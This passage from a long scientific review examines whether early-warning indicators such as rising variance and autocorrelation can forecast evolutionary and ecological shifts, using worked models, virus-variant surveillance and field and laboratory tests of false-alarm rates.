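Most of the five models did about as well as a baseline or slightly worse. The baseline was itself a growth-rate model, which was fitted to sequences from the whole country and gave every state the same forecast. The result therefore shows that modelling the states separately gained little, but it isn't evidence against using growth rates. Many states had hardly any data. California collected 9,220 sequences during the study, while Idaho, Maine and Nebraska collected one each. Models built only for California, which used more local data that was available sooner, did better than those that covered every state.

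Reporting delays can make growth look faster than it is. On 19 February 2025, the available data for the United States outside California showed a new group, 25A, jumping from under 25 per cent to 50 per cent in the latest week. After the remaining sequences had arrived, MacArthur and colleagues found that the rise had been much more gradual. An alarm would still have been correct, because the group became dominant in early March. *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (2026) describes how such delays can distort the estimated advantage of a new variant. Its UK data roughly followed the expected curve when sorted by collection date, but the slope measures only an apparent advantage.

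An alarm for newcomers also depends on how many samples laboratories collect. Abousamra and colleagues found that 1,000 sequences a week were enough for the best 30-day forecasts in the UK and Denmark, and that 200 were nearly enough. But with 200 a week, a variant that makes up 1 per cent of infections appears about twice a week on average, too rarely to measure its growth, and in about 13 per cent of weeks it doesn't appear at all. Researchers can also lose access to data. Bedford and Neher (2026), in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, report that their feed from GISAID, a major database of virus sequences, has not been updated since 1 October 2025. Their team still estimates variant growth every week, using data from open databases.

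## Do slow recovery and rising variance warn of evolutionary shifts?

An alarm that detects new types can go off only once a new type is spreading. Indicators based on critical slowing down could give earlier warning, because they measure how a population recovers from ordinary disturbances. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, call such measures dynamical indicators of resilience. In an evolving population, treating a change in them as a warning is justified only if recovery weakens before the mix of types changes, and weakens in something the observer can measure.

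### Why variance and correlation rise

Suppose that an observer measures a population's deviation *x* from its usual state once per generation. In each generation the population makes good a fixed share *k* of the deviation, and a random disturbance ε, zero on average, adds to what remains:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + ε(t), where a = 1 − k

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of models of fisheries and similar resources, uses it to describe the approach to a collapse. The factor *a* equals e^λ, where λ is the eigenvalue of the stability matrix closest to zero, measured per generation, so *a* rises towards one as λ rises towards zero.

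Multiplying a deviation by *a* multiplies its variance by a². The new disturbance is independent of the old deviation, so its variance σ² simply adds:

V(t+1) = a² V(t) + σ²

The variance stops changing when it is the same on both sides of the equation, which gives V = σ²/(1 − a²). Multiplying the first equation by x(t) and averaging over a long record gives the covariance between successive values, aV, because the disturbance term averages to zero. Dividing by the variance gives their correlation, *a*. This correlation, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is therefore the share of a deviation that survives one generation.

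The table shows both quantities for disturbances with a variance of 1.

| Share recovered per generation | Step-to-step correlation | Variance | Generations to halve a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 10.3 | 14 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 50.3 | 69 |

Variance also depends on the size of the disturbances. If recovery weakens from 20 to 5 per cent per generation while the disturbances shrink by half, the variance falls slightly, from 2.8 to 2.6, although the population has become much more fragile. The autocorrelation between successive generations still rises, from 0.80 to 0.95. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives this as one reason why researchers generally consider autocorrelation the more robust indicator, though changes in the character of the noise can also affect it. Autocorrelation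 also depends on the sampling interval. A population that recovers at a rate of 0.2 per generation has a correlation of 0.82 between successive generations but 0.37 between samples five generations apart.

Both indicators need long records. With *n* measurements, the standard error of an estimated correlation is roughly √((1 − a²)/n), where *a* is the true correlation. If two windows of 50 generations have true correlations of 0.8 and 0.9, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.1, as large as the difference itself. With 500 generations in each window, it falls to about 0.03. *Science at Risk* (2025), an appeal for long-term ecological research, also notes that warning signals lose predictive power as records get shorter.

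A population of many types can deviate in many directions, and recovery usually slows in only one of them. Suppose a measurement combines the full deviation in a fast direction, which recovers by half each generation, with a tenth of the deviation in a slow one, and that independent disturbances of equal size affect both. When recovery in the slow direction weakens from 20 to 5 per cent per generation, the variance in that direction almost quadruples, but the variance of the measurement rises by only 6 per cent. When recovery has fallen to 1 per cent, the measured variance is only 35 per cent above its starting value. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) studies three simple systems with several variables and finds that the usual indicators may appear only very close to the bifurcation, even though the tipping mechanism is the ordinary one.

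The theory works in living populations when the measured quantity is the one that slows down. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012) mapped the bifurcation in laboratory yeast populations and then tracked the populations as they approached it. Fluctuations in population density became larger and lasted longer near the tipping point. The experiment concerned the number of yeast cells, not the types present, which are what change in an evolutionary shift.

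### Flickering between genomes

Some evolutionary shifts happen when the environment slowly changes which genomes are fittest. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects* (2018), a review of how populations move among possible genomes, reports that populations near such a shift flicker between compositions and show hysteresis, meaning that their current state depends on their past states.

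The model behind this idea has 256 possible genomes, each with eight positions and one of two letters at each position. A genome's fitness is the average of eight random contributions, each of which depends on the letter at one position and the letters at four others. A single mutation can therefore change fitness considerably, and the landscape has several separate peaks. Genomes with fitness below a cut-off are lethal and form barriers between the peaks. The population is so large that chance plays no part in reproduction. In a fixed environment, its composition settles into the leading eigenvector of a matrix that combines fitness and mutation. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is the population's growth factor per generation.

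A deviation from the settled composition shrinks by the factor λ₂/λ₁ in each generation, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the largest and second-largest eigenvalues. This ratio corresponds to *a* in the autoregressive process. It approaches one when two groups of genomes on opposite sides of a barrier become almost equally successful.

An invented example with two groups shows how sharp the effect is. Each member of group A leaves 2 offspring in its own group per generation, and each member of either group leaves an average of 0.001 offspring in the other. The environment gradually changes so that members of group B leave more offspring.

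| Offspring of a B member in its own group | Share of B once settled | Generations to halve a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.980 | 5% | 69 |
| 1.998 | 29% | 490 |
| 2.000 | 50% | 693 |
| 2.002 | 71% | 490 |
| 2.020 | 95% | 69 |

When B's reproduction changes by 2 per cent, B goes from 5 to 95 per cent of the population, but the population's growth factor rises by only 1 per cent. Someone monitoring average fitness would hardly notice the shift.

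The same example produces flickering. If small random changes in the environment make B's reproduction vary by 0.002 in either direction, B's settled share varies between 4 and 5 per cent when its reproduction averages 1.980, but between 29 and 71 per cent when it averages 2.000. In the full model, researchers measured the population's average genetic distance from a reference genome, counted in mutations along paths that avoid lethal genomes. As the environment drifted towards a transition, the standard deviation of this distance rose, its distribution became lopsided, and the population took much longer to settle.

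A second version of the model has no drift, only small random changes to the landscape. An index that runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for completely different ones compares the settled compositions in two successive environments. Over two million successive landscapes, the changes in fitness stayed within a narrow range, but the changes in composition had a long tail, so an occasional small change in the environment replaced most of the population.

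Unlike the overlap indicator Q, this index counts all change alike, whether or not it will grow, and requires only a census of genomes. One such index is half the sum of the absolute changes in the types' shares. In the earlier three-type example, it is 0.03 when A gains three points from B by chance and 0.005 when the dangerous newcomer C arrives, so the harmless event scores six times as high. A large value also marks a transition that has already happened, so only the smaller jumps beforehand could serve as a warning.

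Nobody set an alarm threshold in this model or counted false alarms. The figures show trends before a transition that does occur. A randomly varying environment can bring two groups close to equality and then separate them again without a changeover. By symmetry, this should happen about as often as a real changeover, and the population would flicker in both cases.

The time scale is also a practical obstacle. The flickering described here occurs between settled compositions, and near the transition in the two-group example a population needs 693 generations to close half the remaining gap to a settled composition. If the environment changes every few generations, the population averages over the changes and stays mostly where it was. This causes the hysteresis, in which the old composition persists after another has become better. Replicate populations in similar environments could replace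 a long record, since they should differ more from one another near the transition, but few natural populations have replicates.

### Specialists replaced by a generalist

Migration can also cause an abrupt evolutionary transition. *Migration feedback induces emergent ecotypes and abrupt transitions in evolving populations* (Barkan and Wang, 2024) models an asexual population spread over several habitats, each with its own fitness landscape. When migration is weak, each habitat keeps a specialist, a cluster of genotypes suited to local conditions. Stronger migration carries specialists into habitats where they do badly. At a critical migration rate, a generalist that is moderately fit everywhere suddenly replaces them. This abrupt replacement occurs only if migrants can return to a habitat they left.

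Barkan and Wang reduce the transition to two equations, for the specialist population x_N in each of two habitats and the generalist population x_G:

dx_N/dt = (φ − ρ(x_N + x_G) − κ) x_N

dx_G/dt = (μ − ρ(x_N + x_G)) x_G

Here φ is the specialist's growth rate at home, μ the generalist's lower rate in either habitat, ρ the strength of competition and κ the migration rate. The specialists lose migrants at rate κ, while the generalist loses nothing by moving, so the switch occurs at κ = φ − μ.

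With φ = 1, μ = 0.8 and ρ = 1, the critical migration rate is 0.2. As κ rises from 0.10 to 0.19, the specialist population falls only from 0.90 to 0.81, and so does the rate at which it recovers from a change in its own numbers. The other eigenvalue of the stability matrix is κ − 0.2, the growth rate of a few generalists among the specialists. It rises from −0.10 to −0.01, so a small group of generalists takes ten times as long to dwindle. When κ passes 0.2, the specialists fall from 0.8 to zero and the generalists rise from zero to 0.8. The total stays at 0.8 throughout the switch, so the replacement could not be detected by counting all individuals, even after it had happened.

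The slowing down therefore occurs only in the numbers of a type that cannot yet persist, and an observer can see it only if that type keeps arriving. If one generalist arrives per generation by mutation or migration, and generalists die at rate 1 and reproduce slightly more slowly, their average number is one divided by their net rate of decline. This gives 10 individuals at κ = 0.10 and 100 at κ = 0.19, where fluctuations also last ten times as long. These increases are a usable warning, but if one generalist arrives only every thousand generations, generalists are absent more than 99 per cent of the time even at κ = 0.19.

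Barkan and Wang state this condition and suggest that the human gut might meet it, because food continually brings in microbes that cannot persist there, and that immune cells that mutate quickly might too. Experimenters could also add the missing type deliberately. The condition excludes most of the transitions that Q was built for, because in those transitions a dangerous mutant can often grow from the moment it arises, without first declining more and more slowly.

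In simulations with random births and deaths, Barkan and Wang estimated the relaxation time from the autocorrelation of each type's numbers, and it rose towards each transition. Their main plot shows the type that later emerges or vanishes, but an observer would not know in advance which type that is. They did not define an alarm or measure false alarms. The relaxation time also peaks at transitions where one type gradually dies out without being replaced. Those peaks would be false alarms for someone who wanted warning only of abrupt shifts.

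The sudden switch in the numerical example depends on the assumption, in the two equations, that every individual competes equally with every other. If members of the same type compete 5 per cent more strongly with one another, the switch becomes a gradual replacement between κ = 0.16 and κ = 0.24. If they compete 5 per cent less strongly, the specialist and generalist states are both stable in that range, and chance could move the population from one to the other before the relaxation time peaks. Barkan and Wang propose an experiment with three bacterial strains and two antibiotics, in which the gap between the two critical migration rates would show how the strains compete.

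### Genetic diversity in a fragmented habitat

In *Network-based genetic monitoring of landscape fragmentation*, Peled, Kim and Greenbaum (2026) simulate 50 populations of one species, joined by 250 migration links, and remove the links one at a time. After each removal, they calculate every population's expected heterozygosity, a standard measure of genetic diversity based on how often two copies of a gene differ.

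How genetic diversity declines depends on the order in which habitat links are lost. When links disappear at random, or in clusters as farmland expands, diversity hardly changes until about 60 per cent of them have gone, and then it drops steeply. When a barrier such as a road cuts them, more than half the total change occurs in the first quarter of the process. Stable genetic diversity is therefore poor evidence that a habitat is intact.

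To look for a warning, Peled and colleagues used the clustered scenario with a more densely connected starting network, in which the steep drop comes when around 80 to 90 per cent of links have been removed. The standard deviation of diversity across populations rose steadily from early in the process, while the average was still almost flat. This can happen because losses in a few populations affect the standard deviation more than the average. For example, if five populations at the edge of a fifty-population network each lose 40 per cent of their diversity, the average falls by only 4 per cent, but the standard deviation rises from zero to 12 per cent of the original level. Skewness and kurtosis, two measures of the distribution's shape, also changed early but fluctuated more.

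The signal largely disappeared in a single population followed over time. Its standard deviation in a sliding window rose only slightly before the drop, and only the skewness gave a moderate early sign.

Critical slowing down does not cause the rise in variance. The fragmentation model calculates a new equilibrium after each lost link, so the populations have no recovery to slow down. Peled and colleagues therefore left out autocorrelation, which measures stability around a single equilibrium. The variance rises because the populations become more unequal as some lose their connections before others. According to *Network resilience* (2020), a review, however, ten yeast populations that experimenters mixed completely every day showed almost no increase in variation before the tipping point. The daily mixing removed the differences that would have given the signal, which arise in the fragmentation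 model because mixing is lost.

Peled and colleagues plot averages and ranges over 100 simulated fragmentations, all of which run until no links remain. They set no alarm threshold and include no landscape in which fragmentation stops halfway. The standard deviation would presumably rise in such a landscape too, and it might stay high without a steep drop afterward. Real populations also differ in size, and therefore in diversity, from the start, so an observer would need earlier measurements from the same populations. Steigman's (2026) press release about the work, *Protecting Wildlife from Genetic Collapse with Newly Identified Early Warning Signals*, describes a practical toolkit, but Peled and colleagues call their warning analysis a proof of concept.

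The warning also assumes that genetic diversity is at equilibrium, but diversity takes many generations to adjust after a link between populations disappears. In a landscape that fragments quickly, measured diversity will lag behind the damage, so the warning will come late. Genetic differences between populations may respond faster than diversity within them.

### How evolving traits change the signal

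Traits such as body size can also evolve while the environment deteriorates, which changes both the population's fate and its fluctuations. In *Eco-evolutionary processes underlying early warning signals of population declines* (2018), Baruah, Clements and Ozgul wrote that reproductive rate, genetic variation and plasticity (the ability of individuals to adjust within their own lives) control how traits respond, but that the effect of these factors on a population's stability was still unknown.

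In a simple invented model, the environment moves the best value of a trait by 0.1 units per generation, and the population's average trait lags behind it by a distance *d*. The population's growth rate when uncrowded is R = 0.5 − 0.005d², which reaches zero when the trait lags by 10 units. If growth is logistic, the population also recovers from small proportional changes in its size at rate R. Selection moves the average trait by 0.01Gd per generation, where G is the trait's genetic variance. An observer raises an alarm when the recovery rate falls below 0.38.

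| Genetic variance G | Generation of the alarm | Trait change per generation, at generation 100 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 0 | collapse at generation 100 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 0.055 | collapse at generation 201 |
| 2 | 195 | 0.086 | survival; recovery rate settles at 0.375 |

The alarm is correct for the first two populations and false for the third. Evolution delays the second collapse by a century of generations, during which the alarm stays on. In the third population the recovery rate declines by a quarter, and the variance of its fluctuations rises by a third, before selection catches up and the decline stops. Nothing in the early part of that decline distinguishes it from the approach to a collapse. (In this model numbers fall smoothly to zero. A minimum size below which the population cannot recover would make the collapse sudden.)

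Plasticity has the same effect as slower environmental change. If individuals adjust to half of each environmental shift within their lifetimes, the population with G = 0.8 also survives, with its trait 6.25 units behind the optimum. A low reproductive rate strengthens the warning signal. If the maximum growth rate is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the population with G = 2 still survives, but the variance of its fluctuations doubles instead of rising by a third. The same rise in variance therefore indicates different levels of risk in fast-breeding and slow-breeding species.

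Evolution can also cause a collapse that the environment alone would not. In *Ecological changes with minor effect initiate evolution to delayed regime shifts*, Chaparro Pedraza and de Roos (2020) model a species whose young grow up in a nursery habitat and move to an adult habitat at a certain body size. At time 100 in their main simulation, mortality in the adult habitat drops from 2 to 1.5 in the model's units. This change, which could represent the loss of a predator, looks like an improvement and crosses no tipping point. The population begins to oscillate, and it continues to do so indefinitely if the body size at the move cannot evolve.

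If the size at which individuals move from the nursery to the adult habitat can evolve, selection favours moving at a smaller size. The oscillations die down, and biomass and food return almost to their old levels. At about time 290, the average size at the move falls below 0.24, where the existing state disappears. Biomass then drops abruptly in the nursery habitat and rises in the adult one, and the largest individuals end up 32 per cent smaller. With less variation in the trait, the shift comes later. For some settings, the trait keeps evolving back and forth, and the population shifts repeatedly between the two states.

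For most of the delay, this population's fluctuations shrink, the opposite of the standard warning, and its numbers look restored while the trait moves towards the tipping point. Looking for an environmental cause would also fail, because mortality has been constant since time 100. According to University of Amsterdam (2020) material on the study, such shifts need new prediction methods. Recovery might still slow near the end, since the evolving trait acts like a slowly changing environment and the state disappears at a threshold. The study describes a mechanism but gives no error rates for any indicator, so it is unclear how strong or how late that signal would be.

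A later paper by Chaparro-Pedraza, published in 2021, argues that fast environmental change combined with evolution can shift an ecosystem before it crosses a tipping point, according to the summary listed by Eawag, the Swiss institute for aquatic research. An alarm that waits for the recovery rate to fall towards zero could then come too late. Eawag adds that species adapt more to the collapsed state the longer it lasts, so restoration is more likely to succeed if it starts early.

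Some researchers do the reverse and use trait changes as warnings of population collapse. *Network resilience* reports that the age and size at which cod matured changed significantly before heavily fished populations collapsed, and *Science at Risk* describes changes in the body size of whales before their numbers crashed. In a laboratory experiment with small organisms, *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* found that an index combining body size with abundance was more accurate than abundance alone. The cod and whale populations all collapsed, so these cases can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

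The invented model gives a reason to expect many false alarms. At generation 100, the trait is changing fastest in the population that survives, because rapid evolution saves it. An alarm for rapid trait change would therefore flag the safe population and miss the one that cannot evolve. Body size can also shrink because individuals are starving, and then the change does signal trouble. *When do shifts in trait dynamics precede population declines?* (Baruah, Clements and colleagues, 2018) examines the conditions under which the trait changes first. An observer would want to know whether abundance is also falling, because in the model a changing trait with steady numbers is a sign of successful adaptation.

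## How often do these general signals fail when tested?

General signals produce many errors even in simulations. Boettiger and Hastings found that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions. Experiments and field records also have counting errors, short time series and kinds of change that the theory does not cover. Signals are easiest to score in laboratory populations, because the experimenter decides which populations will deteriorate.

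### Starving a microscopic predator

For *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, Clements and Ozgul kept populations of *Didinium nasutum*, a single-celled predator, in 60 tubes. Every day they added about 300 of its prey, *Paramecium caudatum*, to each tube. From day 18 they kept the food constant in a quarter of the tubes and cut it steadily to zero in the others, over 10, 15 or 20 days. Each day they counted the predators in a tenth of the liquid and measured their widths with an imaging instrument. All the populations with declining food had died out by day 45.

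The researchers calculated seven indicators from these data. Five, including autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), describe fluctuations in abundance. The other two are the mean and standard deviation of body width. The researchers put the indicators on a common scale and added them in every possible combination, which gave 127 composite metrics. Because hungry animals shrink, a fall in mean width counted towards an alarm. A metric raised an alarm when it exceeded its running average by one or two standard deviations.

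With a threshold of one standard deviation, the signals gave false alarms in more than half of the populations with constant food. Raising the threshold to two standard deviations reduced this to about 10 per cent, and the best metrics still detected up to 65 per cent of the collapses.

These rates come from only 16 collapses and ten controls. The 10 per cent false-alarm rate is therefore one tube, and if the true rate were 40 per cent, a test of this size would still produce one false alarm or none about one time in twenty. The researchers excluded tubes that never developed a lasting population, and they counted a collapse only if the estimated growth rate fell below replacement level and stayed there until extinction. Ten other populations starved to extinction without meeting this criterion, so the detection rate excludes them. If none of them had given an alarm, including them would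 lower the detection rate from 65 per cent to about 40.

The researchers also used the same tubes to score 127 metrics and to choose the best one. They ranked the metrics by detection rate minus false-alarm rate, and the best scored about 0.7 in the slow treatment and 0.6 in the fast one. With 16 collapses and ten controls, a metric with no predictive value that raised an alarm in 40 per cent of tubes would score zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The best of 127 independent metrics of this kind would score about 0.5 by luck. The real metrics share components, so luck probably contributed less than that, but the researchers would need to test them on new populations to find out how much.

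At the higher threshold, adding body size reduced false alarms and increased detections. The most consistent metric combined the coefficient of variation with the mean and standard deviation of width. At the lower threshold, adding body size made both correct and false alarms come earlier without reducing the number of false ones.

The researchers also report that 85 per cent of the most reliable metrics at the higher threshold included body size, as did about 60 per cent at the lower one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 96 of the 127 combinations include body size. A random selection of metrics would therefore include it about 76 per cent of the time, which is close to the first figure and above the second.

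Body size may have helped because an animal's width is much easier to measure accurately than the number of animals. The tubes held roughly five predators per millilitre and the researchers sampled one millilitre, so chance alone would make a typical count of five vary by more than two.

But width also responds directly to hunger, and the controls never went hungry, so a metric could tell the two groups apart just by detecting that food was declining. No tube had its food cut to a lower level that the population could survive on, so the experiment does not show how often a size alarm would be false in a population that is under stress but safe. Clements and Ozgul also warn that their alarm rule cannot work on long records, because even a stable population will eventually cross a threshold of two standard deviations.

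### How fast the environment changes

The strength of a signal also depends on the speed of the deterioration. In *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, Clements and Ozgul (2016) simulated two types of harvested population, one that collapses suddenly at a fold and one that declines smoothly to zero. They increased the harvest at 11 speeds, including zero, and simulated 100 populations at each speed. They measured the trends in five indicators with Kendall's τ.

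Faster change produced stronger signals in the last 240 observations of every population, but slower change produced stronger signals in the complete records, because the populations survived longer and left more data. The one clear exception was the standard deviation in the model with the smooth decline, which hardly responded to the speed of change.

The parameters of the fold model explain the reversal. The stock can replace at most about 25 units per time step, so without noise it collapses when the harvesting rate reaches about 25. At the fastest increase, 0.1 per step, the rate reaches 25 after 250 steps, so 240 observations cover nearly the whole approach. At the slowest, 0.01 per step, it takes 2,500 steps, so the last 240 observations cover only the final tenth, and the recovery rate has already fallen by about two-thirds when the record begins.

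Clements and Ozgul think the fixed-length analysis is closer to what conservationists face today, because the length of a record usually depends on when monitoring started. If monitoring began late in a slow deterioration, the record would show only a weak trend that would be hard to distinguish from chance. In simulated populations whose harvest never changed, Kendall's τ was centred on zero in both analyses but varied much more in the shorter records.

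### Lakes, seas and two Hawaiian birds

Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) gave the signals a favourable field test in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*. They chose five lakes in Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and the United States whose sudden shifts ecologists understood well, and 14 quantities that should have responded, such as the biomass of particular plankton groups. Two of the quantities shifted twice, which gave 16 records before a shift. For each record, they calculated four indicators: autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness, and the density ratio, which compares slow fluctuations with fast ones.

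The indicators failed in 44 per cent of the 64 cases. At least one indicator gave the expected signal in 14 of the 16 records, but chance alone would produce about the same result. An indicator with no information would rise about half the time, and autocorrelation and the density ratio always rose together, so the four indicators are equivalent to about three coin tosses.

| Result | Records, out of 16 | Expected from coin tosses |
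|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation rose | 10 | 8 |
| Standard deviation rose | 9 | 8 |
| Both rose | 5 | 4 |
| At least one of the four gave the expected signal | 14 | 14 |
| All four did | 1 | 2 |
| None did | 2 | 2 |

Gsell and colleagues also compared each trend with trends in simulated records that had no approaching shift. Only three of the 64 trends were significant in more than half of these comparisons. They had no comparable lakes without a shift, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate in the field.

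Scheffer, whose 2009 review had popularized the signals, told the magazine Resource (2017) that he had already reached a similar conclusion. He said chance plays a part in every shift, so nobody can predict one, but researchers can still measure whether a system is losing vitality. His group had therefore started calling the signals "indicators of resilience" instead of early-warning signals. An indicator of resilience can be right even if no shift follows, so it is harder to prove wrong.

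Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, examined many more records, including ones without dramatic shifts. They used 126 series, averaging 39 years in length, for 55 taxa from algae to seabirds in British lakes and the North Sea. They looked for turning points, where the long-term trend in abundance changed, and checked whether a significant rise in variance or autocorrelation came first.

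They report hits, misses and false alarms as percentages of all three combined. These percentages determine the counts, which give the detection rate and precision.

| | Rising variance | Rising autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 16 | 19 |
| Misses | 64 | 61 |
| False alarms | 90 | 72 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 24% |
| Precision | 15% | 21% |

About four out of five turning points came without a warning, and a similar share of the warnings were false alarms. The two indicators put 43 per cent of the series in different categories. However, a turning point can be a mild change in trend, and Burthe and colleagues did not test for collapses or regime shifts. Their results are strong evidence against using these signals to forecast changes in abundance in general, but weaker evidence about how well the signals work before a true tipping point.

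O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* by classifying the shifts first and including series without shifts. They used plankton records from nine lakes in Europe, Asia and North America. They classified a plankton community as having a critical transition only if it jumped abruptly over time, jumped in response to a small change in temperature and nutrients, spent its time in two distinct states, and showed signs of hysteresis.

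Only four of the 18 communities, one of algae and one of animal plankton in each lake, met these conditions. Neither community in Lake Mendota met them, although earlier work had described a regime shift there. Algae and animal plankton in the same lake often changed in different ways. These results suggest that some earlier tests failed because they looked for slowing down before shifts that were not caused by a bifurcation.

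The researchers then tested the signals on 44 series from communities that tipped, mostly single genera, and 242 from communities that did not. The rolling-window method calculates an indicator over a fixed length of record and tests for a trend. The expanding-window method adds one observation at a time and raises an alarm when the indicator crosses a threshold. The table gives the estimated probability of a correct classification, with 95 per cent credible intervals.

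| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several genera combined, expanding window | 59% (38–77) | 71% (47–87) |
| One genus at a time, expanding window | 57% (37–75) | 67% (45–84) |
| One genus at a time, rolling window | close to 50% | 29% (14–51) |

Every interval includes 50 per cent. A rule that never raised an alarm would have been right for the 85 per cent of series that did not tip.

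These figures are also a best case, because O'Brien and colleagues tried different ways of removing trends and seasonal patterns from the data and, for each method, kept the combination that gave the most correct predictions in the communities that tipped. The most reliable single indicator combined the genera to make their shared changes as smooth as possible. It detected 62 per cent of transitions in monthly data and 70 per cent in yearly data, but gave false alarms in about half of the cases without a transition. If four communities in 18 tip, an alarm from this indicator raises the probability of a transition from 22 per cent to between 26 and 29 per cent.

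Sometimes an indicator gives no warning and nobody knows whether that is correct. Rozek, Camp and Reed (2017), in *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers*, studied the Hawaiʻi creeper and the ʻākepa in a forest refuge. Some biologists argue that both species began to decline around 2000, when an introduced competitor, the Japanese white-eye, started to multiply. Others find that the creeper is increasing and that the ʻākepa has no clear trend.

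The researchers used yearly population estimates from 1987 to 2012 and calculated variance, autocorrelation and skewness in windows of 6 and 13 years. Kendall's τ never exceeded 0.43. Only one of the 18 slopes they tested was clearly different from zero, a rise in the creeper's autocorrelation, which is about as many as chance would produce.

Rozek and colleagues take this as evidence that the birds are not declining, but the record is too short to be good evidence either way. If the true correlation between successive years is 0.5, an estimate from 13 years has a standard error of about 0.24, and one from six years about 0.35. With errors this large, a substantial loss of resilience could easily go unnoticed. Biologists disagree about whether the birds are declining, so the absence of a warning could be either correct or a missed transition.

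### What produces false alarms

Some false alarms come from the way the indicators are calculated. Jäger and Füllsack generated series from 12 simple growth and decay curves and added random noise, either constant in size or proportional to the value. None of these series can have a critical transition, yet variance and autocorrelation both rose in 11 of the 24 combinations of curve and noise, including exponential growth, logistic growth and logarithmic decay.

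One of their cases, quadratic growth, shows how this happens. The curve rises from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the indicators use a window of 500 steps. At first the curve is almost flat, so the window contains little except noise and successive values are nearly uncorrelated. In the last window the curve climbs by about 0.1, which alone raises the standard deviation to about 0.03 and the correlation to about 0.9. Both signals appear because the curve is getting steeper, even though recovery is not slowing down.

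Subtracting a smooth trend removed all 11 false alarms, but rescaling the data removed none. Jäger and Füllsack also found that both signals disappeared from the global surface temperature record after they removed the trend. They recommend always doing so, but ask whether it could hide genuine signals. Their simulations could not show whether it does. In the lake data, O'Brien and colleagues found that accuracy depended strongly on how they removed trends and seasonal patterns. Removing seasonal patterns can create false signals when a plankton genus is nearly absent for long periods.

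Lopsided interactions can produce false alarms that survive any such correction. Suppose that one group of types strongly affects a second group, which hardly affects the first. A small random surplus in the first group then causes a large, temporary swing in the second, although both groups always return to normal. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, call such an episode a pseudo-bifurcation. They reduce the problem to two equations, where *n* is the deviation of the driving group and *r* that of the responding group:

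dn/dt = −αn + r/κ + noise

dr/dt = κn − αr + noise

The number κ measures how lopsided the interaction is, and it equals one when the two groups affect each other equally. The eigenvalues are −α + 1 and −α − 1 for any κ, so changing κ brings the system no closer to a bifurcation. When α = 2, for example, the eigenvalues stay at −1 and −3 as κ increases from 1 to 10, but the variance of *r* becomes 13 times as large and the correlation between values one time unit apart rises from 0.29 to 0.51. An observer would see both of the usual warnings, although the population was as stable as before.

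These equations also suggest a way to tell lopsided interactions from a real bifurcation. With the same eigenvalues, the correlation over one time unit cannot exceed about 0.53 however large κ becomes, while it approaches one near a real bifurcation. High variance with a correlation that levels off would therefore point to lopsided interactions. An observer would need a long record to see the difference.

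False alarms can occur even when κ stays constant. Troude and colleagues simulated ten interacting variables with fixed eigenvalues between −1 and −10. With κ = 30, the variables' average repeatedly made large excursions. During these excursions, the estimated recovery rate came close to zero and the variance and autocorrelation rose, as they would before a bifurcation. The excursions did not occur with κ = 1 and the same noise.

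Pseudo-bifurcations occur in systems whose eigenvectors are not at right angles, which can also make the overlap indicator Q respond to harmless fluctuations. In the Tangled Nature model, the effects of two species on each other are set independently, so lopsided pairs are common, although Cairoli and colleagues found orthogonal directions when they checked. Troude and colleagues argue that pseudo-bifurcations are probably much more common than real ones. Their real-world data are recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures, so the share of false alarms that pseudo-bifurcations cause in living populations is unknown.

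A signal can also correctly detect slowing recovery when no collapse is coming, because recovery slows before some smooth and reversible changes too. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, therefore conclude that the signals cannot identify the type of transition on their own. The collapses in the *Didinium* experiment were probably smooth transitions, so the signals' success there is weak evidence that they can forecast abrupt shifts.

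### Can anything warn of a shift caused by chance?

Variance and autocorrelation tend to rise in records that end in a chance escape from a stable state, which is the source of the prosecutor's fallacy described earlier. In a 2013 comment, the ecologist John Drake argued that if fluctuations look different before a chance escape, an observer might be able to forecast one.

Boettiger and Hastings rejected this in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, a reply published the same year. They simulated 20,000 series from a population model with two stable states and 20,000 from a model with only one. From each set they selected the few hundred series with very large deviations, whether or not a shift followed. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these deviations in both models. In the second model the rise cannot be a warning of a shift, because the system has no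 other stable state to move to.

The proposed explanation for the pattern comes from the theory of large deviations. The average wait for a deviation of size *L* grows as exp(L²/σ²), where σ is the noise strength, so large deviations are very rare. The excursion itself takes time proportional only to log(L/σ), about as long as the return, so any warning would be just as brief.

Drake is right that a population that has already moved towards the border is more likely to cross it than one at its average. To illustrate how much more likely, the table shows the probability that a population reaches the border before it returns to its average. In this invented example, the population's typical deviation is one unit, the border is four units from the average, and the pull back to the average grows in proportion to the deviation.

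| Distance already covered | Probability of reaching the border first |
|---|---|
| 2 of 4 units | 0.6% |
| 3 of 4 units | 4% |
| 3.5 of 4 units | 18% |

An alarm raised three-quarters of the way to the border would be false about 24 times out of 25. In a real population the pull usually weakens near the border, which would make false alarms somewhat less common. But the information comes from the population's position, so a simple count would work as well as variance or autocorrelation.

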